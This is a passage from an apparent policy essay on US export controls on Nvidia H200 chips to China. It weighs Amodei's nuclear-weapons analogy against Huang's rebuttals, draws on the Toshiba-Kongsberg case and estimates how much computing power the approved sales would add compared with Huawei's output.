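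Chip controls help keep Claude ahead because a Chinese company with less compute will probably train a weaker model and will have less capacity to serve customers abroad. Several investors told Olson that better Chinese models would mostly lower prices for mid-level AI, and that Anthropic could still prosper by selling its best models to drug companies, banks and armed forces. If they are right, Anthropic gains less from the controls than its critics suppose, but it still gains something, because its most profitable customers pay to use a model that is better than its competitors.

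Anthropic also buys a great deal of compute. While factory capacity and memory are scarce, making fewer chips for China may leave room to make more that Anthropic can rent. Anthropic's critics seldom mention this benefit, but it may be the more immediate one for a company that told investors it had struggled to find enough chips.

Critics have called this protectionism and regulatory capture. Protectionism means shielding domestic companies from foreign competition, which describes the controls' effect on American AI developers fairly well, whether or not anyone intends it. Regulatory capture means bending rules to favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", though he was talking mainly about state AI laws and their effect on start-ups.

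Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. On China, he said that Anthropic had given up revenue.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, even those based outside China. It later estimated the cost at several hundred million dollars. That was a substantial sacrifice for a company whose quarterly sales had just passed $1 billion, and Amodei said no other leading AI company had done the same.

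The ban is good but imperfect evidence that he means what he says about China, because keeping Chinese customers out also helps protect Claude from distillation. Anthropic may also have wanted to win favour in Washington and capture its regulators, but it had not managed either. The Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute about using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Trump called its leaders "leftwing nut jobs", as Olson recounts.

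The timing of Amodei's statements is more persuasive. He wanted to ban even the H20 in January 2025, when Anthropic had little to do with Nvidia. By Davos he had a reason to keep quiet, since Nvidia was offering Anthropic money and chips it needed, but he didn't change his position. Capture also explains the chip controls poorly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta benefit from them just as much, while Anthropic bears most of the burden of arguing for them.

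### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia's interest is easier to see because it sells the chips. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". Such sales do benefit the seller, but the statement leaves out what the buyer does with the chips.

Huang has a similar interest in open-weight models. Many companies can build on a free model, and they all need chips to run it, so Nvidia does better with many AI developers than with a few dominant ones. Olson points to this when she contrasts the two men's strategies. Nvidia's stake in Anthropic hardly changes these incentives. If Chinese competition cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, Nvidia would lose about $2 billion on the shares it bought in November, which is small compared with the sales Huang hoped to make in China.

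But simple greed doesn't explain Huang's position very well either. Nvidia was short of GPUs in 2026 and could sell nearly everything it made to customers outside China. It would also have to pay the 25 percent tariff on chips sold to China, so it would make less money on them than on chips sold in the US, unless Chinese buyers paid more or took old stock that Americans didn't want. Huang seems to care more about keeping Chinese developers on CUDA for the next twenty years, which is still a commercial interest but is also the reason he gives in public.

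He has also put money into companies regardless of their politics or their loyalty to his chips. He told Patel that he tries to invest in all the leading AI developers because he doesn't think Nvidia should pick winners. This is good business, since nearly all of them buy from him. It also means he helped finance Anthropic, the best-known opponent of his China policy.

### What motives can show

When a company stands to gain from a claim that only it can verify, outsiders should want independent evidence, and this applies to both Anthropic and Nvidia. Anthropic decides who gets to examine its strongest models, and its warnings about what those models can do also advertise them. Huang gave no source for the "millions" of chips he said Huawei had shipped, a number that makes Nvidia's sales look harmless.

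Motive matters much less where the evidence is public. Anyone can calculate an H200's total processing performance from Nvidia's own figures, and Amodei and Huang would get the same answer. A self-interested person can also be right. A company that makes seat belts will profit from a law requiring them, but that doesn't affect whether they save lives.

People's interests may mainly affect which arguments they make. Amodei talks about the danger of Chinese AI and says little about what Nvidia might lose over twenty years, while Huang does the reverse. Neither has much reason to develop the other's best point, so it helps to listen to people who have less at stake, or who could lose something if their advice were followed. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, which is a reason to think he is sincere in opposing the sales but has no bearing on whether he is right about CUDA.

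## Whether the nuclear weapons comparison holds

Anyone can check Amodei's argument that selling AI chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, whatever he stood to gain from making it. People have interpreted the comparison in two ways.

On the modest reading, the comparison is about which benefits should count when deciding whether to allow a sale. Supporters of the chip sales said that America would make money and that more of the world would rely on American hardware. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* reports that Amodei questioned whether this strengthens American influence. He imagined a sale that would have both benefits and still be a disaster. If the US sold warheads to North Korea, Boeing would make a profit and have the whole North Korean market for missile casings, and nobody would count that in the deal's favour.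 When a product gives a rival decisive power, the seller's profit and market share shouldn't count. Anyone who cites them in support of selling the H200 therefore still has to show that the chip wouldn't give China that kind of power.

Listeners can also take Amodei to mean that AI chips are as dangerous as warheads, but his argument doesn't need that claim. A single example, however extreme, is enough to show that a line of reasoning can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show that chips resemble warheads.

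Suppose, for illustration, that it would cost America the equivalent of $10 trillion if China got decisive AI first. If chip sales raised the probability of that by half a percentage point, the expected cost would be $50 billion, as much as Huang said China's whole AI market was worth. If they raised it by only a thousandth as much, the expected cost would be $50 million, and Nvidia's sales would matter a great deal. Amodei can therefore ignore the profit only if the chips make a real difference to what China can do, and he has to show that they do because it isn't as obvious as it is with warheads.

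Amodei's example also represents the argument about market share unfairly. North Korea wouldn't need Boeing once it had the casings, but Huang expects Chinese developers to keep depending on Nvidia's software. If he is right, market share is itself a source of American power.

### Huang's replies

Patel put the Boeing comparison to Huang in their April 2026 interview. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang said. Patel then made a comparison to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses. He said America doesn't want to send it to other countries. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy".

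"We're not enriched uranium," Huang said later. "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." When Patel said that compute wasn't a nuclear weapon but "enables a weapon of a kind", Huang answered that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and even electricity. He also thought the comparison itself did harm by frightening Americans into hating AI.

Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that Huang gave a Stanford class another reason. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". This is his weakest reply, because most of those people have graphics cards for playing games, and the harmlessness of those cards is no reason to worry less about AI chips.

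Huang's point about electricity is much better. It works like Amodei's example, which shows that a sale can be wrong even though it is good for American business. Huang shows that a sale can be acceptable even though the product helps someone make a weapon, since almost everything an economy produces does that to some extent. Patel replied that the US already restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. Huang said the chip industry sells China a lot of memory and processors, and that he thinks this is right.

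The two examples raise the practical question of how much a product adds to a dangerous capability and how easily the buyer could get it elsewhere. China generates plenty of electricity, so refusing to sell it any would achieve nothing, but refusing to sell it AI chips could make a difference because they are scarce there.

Huang's complaint that the comparison causes fear would stand even if the comparison were accurate. But TechSpot reports that Huang himself compared the AI race to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, in an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan.

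### How a chip differs from a warhead

A warhead has no ordinary civilian use, so refusing to sell one does not harm hospitals or schools, whereas an H200 can help design a drug or translate a book. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is not itself a weapon, and that its most common uses will probably be commercial or, in armed forces, tasks such as supporting decisions. Withholding chips therefore harms people who threaten nobody. But the same chips can also be put to military use. Huang expects the Chinese military to avoid American AI technology, yet Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese universities closely tied to the country's military industry bought servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips.

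Chips also differ from warheads in how much quantity matters. One warhead can destroy a city, but the danger from H200s comes from linking thousands of them. A Tom's Hardware reader joked that a single GPU is like "0.001% of an atomic bomb factory". By that estimate, 100,000 chips equal one factory, and by May 2026 BIS had approved enough chips for almost nine. A numerical limit therefore makes sense for chips, and a 50 percent cap on H200s is reasonable to discuss, though nobody would propose a limit of that kind for selling warheads to North Korea.

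Chips also age faster than warheads. A warhead can last for decades with maintenance, whereas the H200 was already a generation behind when Trump approved its sale. A mistaken chip sale should therefore do less lasting damage. But old chips have kept their value surprisingly well. In May 2026 Huang said that GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were "rising in price faster than good wine" because demand for compute had grown so much, according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026). If Amodei is right that the next few years are critical, H200s sold now will still be useful during that period. Models trained on them can also remain in use after the chips are gone.

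Huang relies most on the argument that China can make its own chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) partly supports him, judging that China's older chipmaking machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry chips' circuits) in 2026. AEI concludes that America and its allies should restrict those machines too.

But North Korea can also make its own nuclear weapons, and first tested one in 2006. Nobody thinks this makes it sensible to sell the country more. Huang therefore has to show that Nvidia's sales would add little to what China would have anyway, not only that China can make some AI chips.

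North Korea is the most misleading part of the comparison. North Korea is a poor, isolated country under United Nations sanctions, while China is the world's second-largest economy, trades heavily with America and spent part of 2026 discussing AI safety with Washington. The comparison makes China sound less reasonable than it is. It also makes China sound weaker, because North Korea lacks the engineers and industry to turn a million chips into a lasting military advantage, and China may have both.

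### Uranium and reactors

Patel's uranium version is closer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) had already compared training an AI model with enriching uranium. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and both depend on physical inputs that governments might be able to track. Strictly, the paper says, a chip is more like a centrifuge, which does the enriching, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. The material that the chips process is data.

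Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), proposing to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

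But their proposal is mainly about keeping chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. They expect deterrence to restrain the great powers, because each could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. They would encourage China to guard its own chips, just as America wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium. Although they reject the idea that chips should be sold to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, they treat China as a rival with which America must coexist. That is very different from North Korea's role in Amodei's comparison.

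Patel was also wrong about how countries handle uranium. The US has exported enriched uranium for decades. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. Suppliers decide what to sell based on the grade, amount and buyer, and inspectors check what happens to it. This system is closer to the January rule, with its performance limits and conditions, than to a ban.

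Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes a similar agreement for AI chips. Countries that made verifiable commitments to safe and secure practices, and kept them, could buy large quantities of the best chips.

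Chips are harder to monitor than uranium. Uranium gives off radiation that inspectors can measure, which helps them detect it at borders and confirm what a plant is doing. Chips give off no such radiation, and a camera can show that a chip is still in its rack but not what it is calculating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the more general point that export controls depend on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, but provide no means of doing so. Used carefully, the uranium comparison therefore supports holding chips back until such checks work and selling them after that, which is a better argument for Amodei's policy than the one about warheads.

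AI also has a risk with no clear nuclear equivalent. Knowing how to design a bomb is of limited use without the material, but a company can publish a finished model for anyone to download. Sastry and colleagues point out that this lets people skip the training, the part that needs the most compute. A 2026 Lawfare article says that nobody can physically contain a deployed model as they could enriched uranium. According to the article, Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. H200s sold to an approved Chinese company could therefore help train the sort of model that Mowshowitz pictured North Korea downloading.

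In one respect, though, chips are easier to control. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

Reactor technology is a more revealing parallel, because America did sell it to China. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse agreed to supply four power reactors and share the technology behind them. China wanted electricity, Westinghouse wanted a large new market, and the US government accepted some risk that the knowledge would help China's military. In 2018 Trump's first administration tightened the rules, saying that China was diverting civil nuclear technology to military uses. The motives behind the H200 sales are similarly mixed. But AI chips can be used for almost anything, unlike reactors, which mainly produce electricity.

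Machine tools are the best comparison for AI chips. A computer-controlled milling machine can shape parts for a power station or a warship, and the seller can't tell which by looking at it. Like AI chips, machine tools are used to make other things and have many civilian uses, and buyers who can't get good ones may manage with something worse. The main difference is that a few machine tools can transform a shipyard, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips.

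### Toshiba's milling machines

In 1981 a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba arranged to sell the Soviet Union four machines for milling ships' propellers. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

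The sale broke the rules of COCOM, a committee through which America and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. The rules barred machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. The number of axes served as a technical threshold, as total processing performance does for chips. Toshiba Machine's propeller mills had nine axes, but the company told the Japanese government that it was selling a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. A second order, for four smaller machines, followed in 1983.

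American intelligence first learned of the machines in 1986, about five years after the first deal. Japan denied the sale until mid-1987, according to a chronology in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990). A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, and the government barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. Two senior executives of the parent company resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Congress imposed trade sanctions in August 1988. By then Japan had significantly tightened its enforcement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*.

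The Soviet Union paid about $28 million for the eight machines. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so even the lowest is about 35 times the price. If these estimates are even roughly right, Toshiba Machine's revenue was a very poor guide to whether the sale was wise. Amodei wanted to make this point with his warhead comparison, and the milling machines illustrate it without exaggerating the product.

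But the case also shows how uncertain claims of harm can be. The highest estimate of the cost is a hundred times the lowest, and King's College London says the true figure is hard to determine. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. If they became quieter before the sale, the Soviet Union had found another way to improve them, and the machines mattered less than people thought.

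Officials had their own reasons for stressing the damage. In the CIA article, a personal account, one of the agency's officers writes that many in the Defense Department leaked intelligence about the machines to argue for much more spending on submarines. Some in Congress used it to stir up anger at Japan over trade. People who want something else from Washington may also exaggerate or play down the harm from AI chip sales.

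### The argument without the warheads

Like Amodei, many researchers have compared AI to nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that comparing them can still provide useful concepts, help identify policies that won't work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

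Some of the lessons she collects support Amodei. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that they are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, which is a reason to want a large lead. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that rivals in AI would also stay close behind however tight the security. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to gain time through secrecy. But a spy can't copy a hundred thousand chips, so withholding hardware may work better than hiding ideas.

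The history of the Baruch Plan is less favorable to Amodei's argument. America proposed the plan in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China has the same reason to reject a coalition that keeps the best chips for its members.

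Amodei could drop the nuclear comparison and keep most of his argument. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) restates Patel's argument for controls without such a comparison: Chinese AI could be decisive in a war with America, chip controls can prevent that, and America should use its advantage in compute. The principle about profit does not need the comparison either, since the Toshiba case supports it better than North Korea does.

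Without the nuclear comparison, Amodei would lose the suggestion that the answer is obvious. Nobody needs to calculate anything before refusing to sell a warhead, but a decision about chips depends on how powerful AI will soon become and how much the exports would add to China's compute. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence being close, and that progress had reached a plateau. Rapid advances since then have undermined that defence of the sales. Working out how much the H200 would add requires counting chips, and the nuclear comparison doesn't help with that.

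## How much computing power the sales would give China

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of about 880,000 AI chips to Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures the resources going into AI, Huawei, which makes most of China's own AI chips, will produce about as much processing power in 2026 as 880,000 H200s have, coincidentally the same number. If Nvidia delivered everything BIS had approved, China would gain about as much processing power as Huawei will produce that year.

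### What China can make, and what limits it

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips. Huang told Patel in April that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, which will be about right by the end of 2026. But the average Nvidia chip made that year will have nearly seven times the computing power of the average Ascend, so Huawei's output will come to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6 percent at the top of the estimated range.

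The next table compares the main chips on the two measures in the export rules. The 910C's processing figure comes from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, and the figures for the two newer Huawei chips are calculated from the speeds Epoch AI gives.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | about 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | about 8,000 | 4,000 |
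| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

Some comparisons rate Huawei's chips more highly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. The disagreement probably comes from the bit length of the numbers the chips process. The 950PR performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, while the H100 reaches the same rate on 8-bit numbers, which is twice the work by the measure BIS uses.

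Huawei's 2026 chips have a third less processing power than its 2025 chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire suggested that Huawei might be struggling to make advanced chips at home, and that TSMC might have made most or all of the processors in the older chips. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and worked on the same question in government in 2024.

Epoch AI's explanation is yield, the share of chips that work. A factory prints many processor dies on each silicon wafer. A single defect can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of dies work when each measures 137 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent would work at 665 square millimetres and 35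 percent at 400. Huawei seems to have accepted a weaker chip so it could make more of them.

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes these dies on older equipment because of the export controls. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. But SMIC is no longer short of capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that millions of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of those wafers.

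The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and the US has restricted their sales of it to China since December 2024. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the restrictions took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

China's own memory makers are only starting to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that in October 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was planning to produce HBM3E, the type in the H200, even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked. A month later, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

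Huawei has got round the memory shortage partly by using slower, more plentiful memory in half of the 1.5 million chips, the 950PRs. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The remaining 320,000 or so are 950DTs, of which 240,000 would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Given Downing's finding, even that number looks optimistic.

Demand far exceeds this supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent.

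### What 880,000 H200s would add

A calculation of what the approved chips would add to this needs several assumptions:

- All the approved chips are H200s, and Nvidia delivers them within a year. (It had sold none to Chinese companies by mid-May, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.)
- An H200 has a TPP of 15,800. The H100 has the same processing power, so Epoch AI's "H100 equivalents" are also H200 equivalents.
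- Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI computing power, the share that Epoch AI uses in its own model.
- The American data centre is Colossus in Memphis, with the chips it had in June 2025, namely 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. A GB200, a Blackwell product, counts as about 2.5 H200s.
- Every chip runs at its rated speed.

Multiplying 880,000 by 15,800 gives a total of about 13.9 billion. The same sum for the others gives:

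| | H200 equivalents | Total TPP (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| H200s approved by May 2026 | 880,000 | 13.9 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | 13.9 |
| All Chinese production in 2026 | 1.1 million | 17.4 |
| Colossus, June 2025 | 276,000 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million | 363 |

The H200s would add about 80 percent to the computing power China gets each year from chips it makes itself. There would be enough of them to fill xAI's Colossus data center three times, and Nvidia would need about two weeks to make them.

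Memory bandwidth gives almost the same answer. The H200s together would have about 10 percent more than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

For training, though, 80 percent is too low. Training needs fast memory as well as processing power, and the 950PR's memory is slow. Because fast memory was so scarce, Huawei designed the chip for the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the user's text and memory speed matters less. Excluding the 950PRs, Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to about 500,000 H200s, so the approved chips would add nearly twice as much computing power for training as Huawei could. The Straits Times also reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones to run the finished models.

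Colossus was the world's largest AI data centre at the end of 2025, according to McGuire, but American companies have been building bigger ones. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that 280,000 H200s would match Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, as of March 2026. It also estimated that at the full export cap, DeepSeek's computing power would approach that of individual data centres that American companies planned for 2026. So a Chinese company that received every approved chip could compete with one large American data centre, but American companies would have several.

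### Why published estimates differ

Most published estimates of the effect are above 80 percent. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the cap in the January rule at about 890,000 H200 equivalents. It assumed Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to Americans, then halved the American sales and added AMD's chips. If CNAS is right, BIS had by May approved almost everything the cap allowed.

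CNAS thought this was more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, which it forecast at 390,000 H200 equivalents. It averaged two other forecasts to get that figure and called the result very uncertain. In January, McGuire calculated in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power installed in China that year by 250 percent, which implies Chinese production of about 400,000. IAPS also estimated an increase of more than 250 percent if sales reached the full cap.

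Epoch AI's later estimate of Chinese production is nearly three times as high. On that basis, McGuire's million H200s would add about 90 percent. The early forecasts were probably too low because of their assumptions about memory. One of the two behind CNAS's figure assumed that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit all Chinese production, but Huawei then made half its chips without that kind of memory.

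The sales therefore look less dramatic than critics claimed in January, though still large. The early forecasts may be more accurate for 2027 than for 2026, since Huawei will no longer have its foreign stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about a million H100 equivalents a year by 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

Bigger sales would matter far more. In December 2025 McGuire concluded that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029, even with generous assumptions about Huawei. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would give each company nearly three times as much computing power as Colossus. The rule doesn't permit that many, but buyers asked for more than 3.4 million, and BIS can change the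 cap.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much AI computing power America would acquire relative to China. It counted only chips made in 2026, and assumed that China would spend a fixed sum on H200s and get up to $15 billion in government subsidies. With no exports and no smuggling, America would acquire 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would acquire 1.3 to 4 times as much if American companies mostly calculated with 8-bit numbers, or 2.1 to 6.7 times as much if they made full use of Blackwell's higher speed on 4-bit numbers. The estimates for unlimited sales indicate what could happen if Washington removed its cap.

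The institute also questioned how far behind the H200 is. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times better at running models, but the institute attributed a factor of 2 to Blackwell's use of shorter numbers and 3.5 to a comparison with poorly connected H200s. Blackwell also costs more, which accounts for another factor of 2.5. That leaves Blackwell with an advantage of about 1.7 times for the same money. For training, a company could match a Blackwell system with H200s by paying about 50 percent more. David Sacks's description of the H200 as a "lagging" chip is accurate, but it offers little reassurance because a rich Chinese company would gladly pay the difference.

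In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued, by contrast, that China didn't need H200s because it already had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, against 44 percent for the US, and even had a surplus.

ITIF's figures cover computing power across all data centres. CNAS used Epoch AI's figures for AI supercomputers in early 2025, which gave America about 74 percent of the total and China about 14 percent. Patel estimated that America had ten times as much total AI computing power as China. The narrower measures are better here because ordinary servers are of little use for training large models. Any surplus China had in 2025 was also gone by November 2026, when its biggest technology companies were complaining of a shortage.

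### Could Huawei make up the difference with more chips?

Huang told Patel that China could make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them, since it has plenty of cheap electricity. He is mostly right about the electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The CloudMatrix can perform about 300 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with about 180 quadrillion for the Nvidia rack. Huawei's system therefore uses a little over twice as much electricity for the same calculation.

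H200s also use more electricity than Blackwell chips. Judging by the Institute for Progress's server figures, Huawei chips need only about one and a half times as much electricity as H200s for the same computing power. The 880,000 approved chips would draw about 1.1 gigawatts at full load, so matching them with Huawei chips might take 1.7 gigawatts. China can supply the extra 0.6 gigawatts, and the cost is not prohibitive, since energy makes up only about a tenth of the cost of a large American training system.

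Huawei's prices aren't a serious obstacle either. The institute estimated in 2025 that, per dollar, the H200 offered only about 16 percent more processing power and 32 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

Linking the chips is harder. In training, thousands of chips work on parts of the same calculation and must keep exchanging results, and a chip waiting for data sits idle. Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell chips so that all of them can send data to one another at the same time, at 900 gigabytes per second each. The CloudMatrix does this for 384 chips, but at 400 gigabytes per second each.

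Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips at a seemingly higher speed, about 1,000 gigabytes per second. But this measures only how fast each chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to pass through several sets of switches shared with other chips, which may delay it. The system should work well if programmers can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

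Many recent models suit this design because they consist of numerous "experts", small networks of which only a few work on each piece of text. A developer can spread the experts across more chips, so each chip has less to store and calculate. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but says that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge them. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September that the company had shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

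DeepSeek, however, never completed a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software caused much of the trouble. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as the H100, though its rated processing power is about 76 percent of the H100's. At 60 percent, a company would need about 167,000 910Cs to match the processing power of 100,000 H200s, fewer than the 200,000 to 300,000 implied by Patel's estimate.

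Huang's argument fails mainly because Huawei can't make enough chips. To replace 880,000 H200s, it would have to make about 1.75 million more 950DTs. That is seven times as many as China could equip with its own high-bandwidth memory in 2026, even by Epoch AI's estimate. Huang said that linking more chips would also solve the problem of slow memory. It does help, because each chip adds its own memory, but each added chip also uses up more of China's limited memory supply.

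Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory will ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could obtain 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese producers could supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's weak processors will hold it back more than memory will. Huawei plans to stack processor dies to fit in more transistors, but not in its AI chips until 2030. Even in an optimistic case, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

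That would still be 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents, at least 13 times as much as Huawei made in 2026, and 880,000 old H200s would matter little by comparison. The sales would make the most difference in 2027 and 2028, after the foreign stockpile runs out and before China's own memory industry grows. Amodei is also most worried about those years.

### What more chips would do for Chinese models

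AI companies use chips for much more than training the models they release. The largest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research. More chips let a company test more ideas at once and serve more customers, whose payments can fund further research. IAPS calculated that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

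Amodei's guess about falling training costs gives a rough estimate of how much time the extra chips would save China. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold each year, multiplying China's computing power by 1.8 saves log 1.8 ÷ log 4 of a year, or about five months. The 3.4 million chips that buyers requested would have multiplied it by about four and saved a year. Both figures are probably too high, because China already has many chips from earlier years, so the new ones would increase its total by a smaller proportion.

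Five months is a long time compared with the gap between the best released American and Chinese models, which was still only months in late 2026.

By the same formula, America should lead by about 2.2 years, because Nvidia makes about 21 times as much computing power as China does. China is much closer than that, so the formula evidently leaves out a lot. Chinese companies have also bought, rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, and they can read published research. American companies divide their chips among many competing developers and hundreds of millions of users. They also hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so a comparison of released models can understate their lead.

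Chinese companies say that the shortage is slowing them down. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, and the latest example at the time of McGuire's analysis was a technical paper from December 2025. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that the company's next model would take longer to train. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba also warned that they might cut back their expansion plans.

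Both companies were responding partly to new American limits on renting chips abroad, and a chip shortage is a convenient explanation for a late product, but they were also spending as if the shortage were real. Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026), a Chinese report, says Tencent invested 166.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined, and was closing loss-making businesses to pay for chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected the shortage to last another two years.

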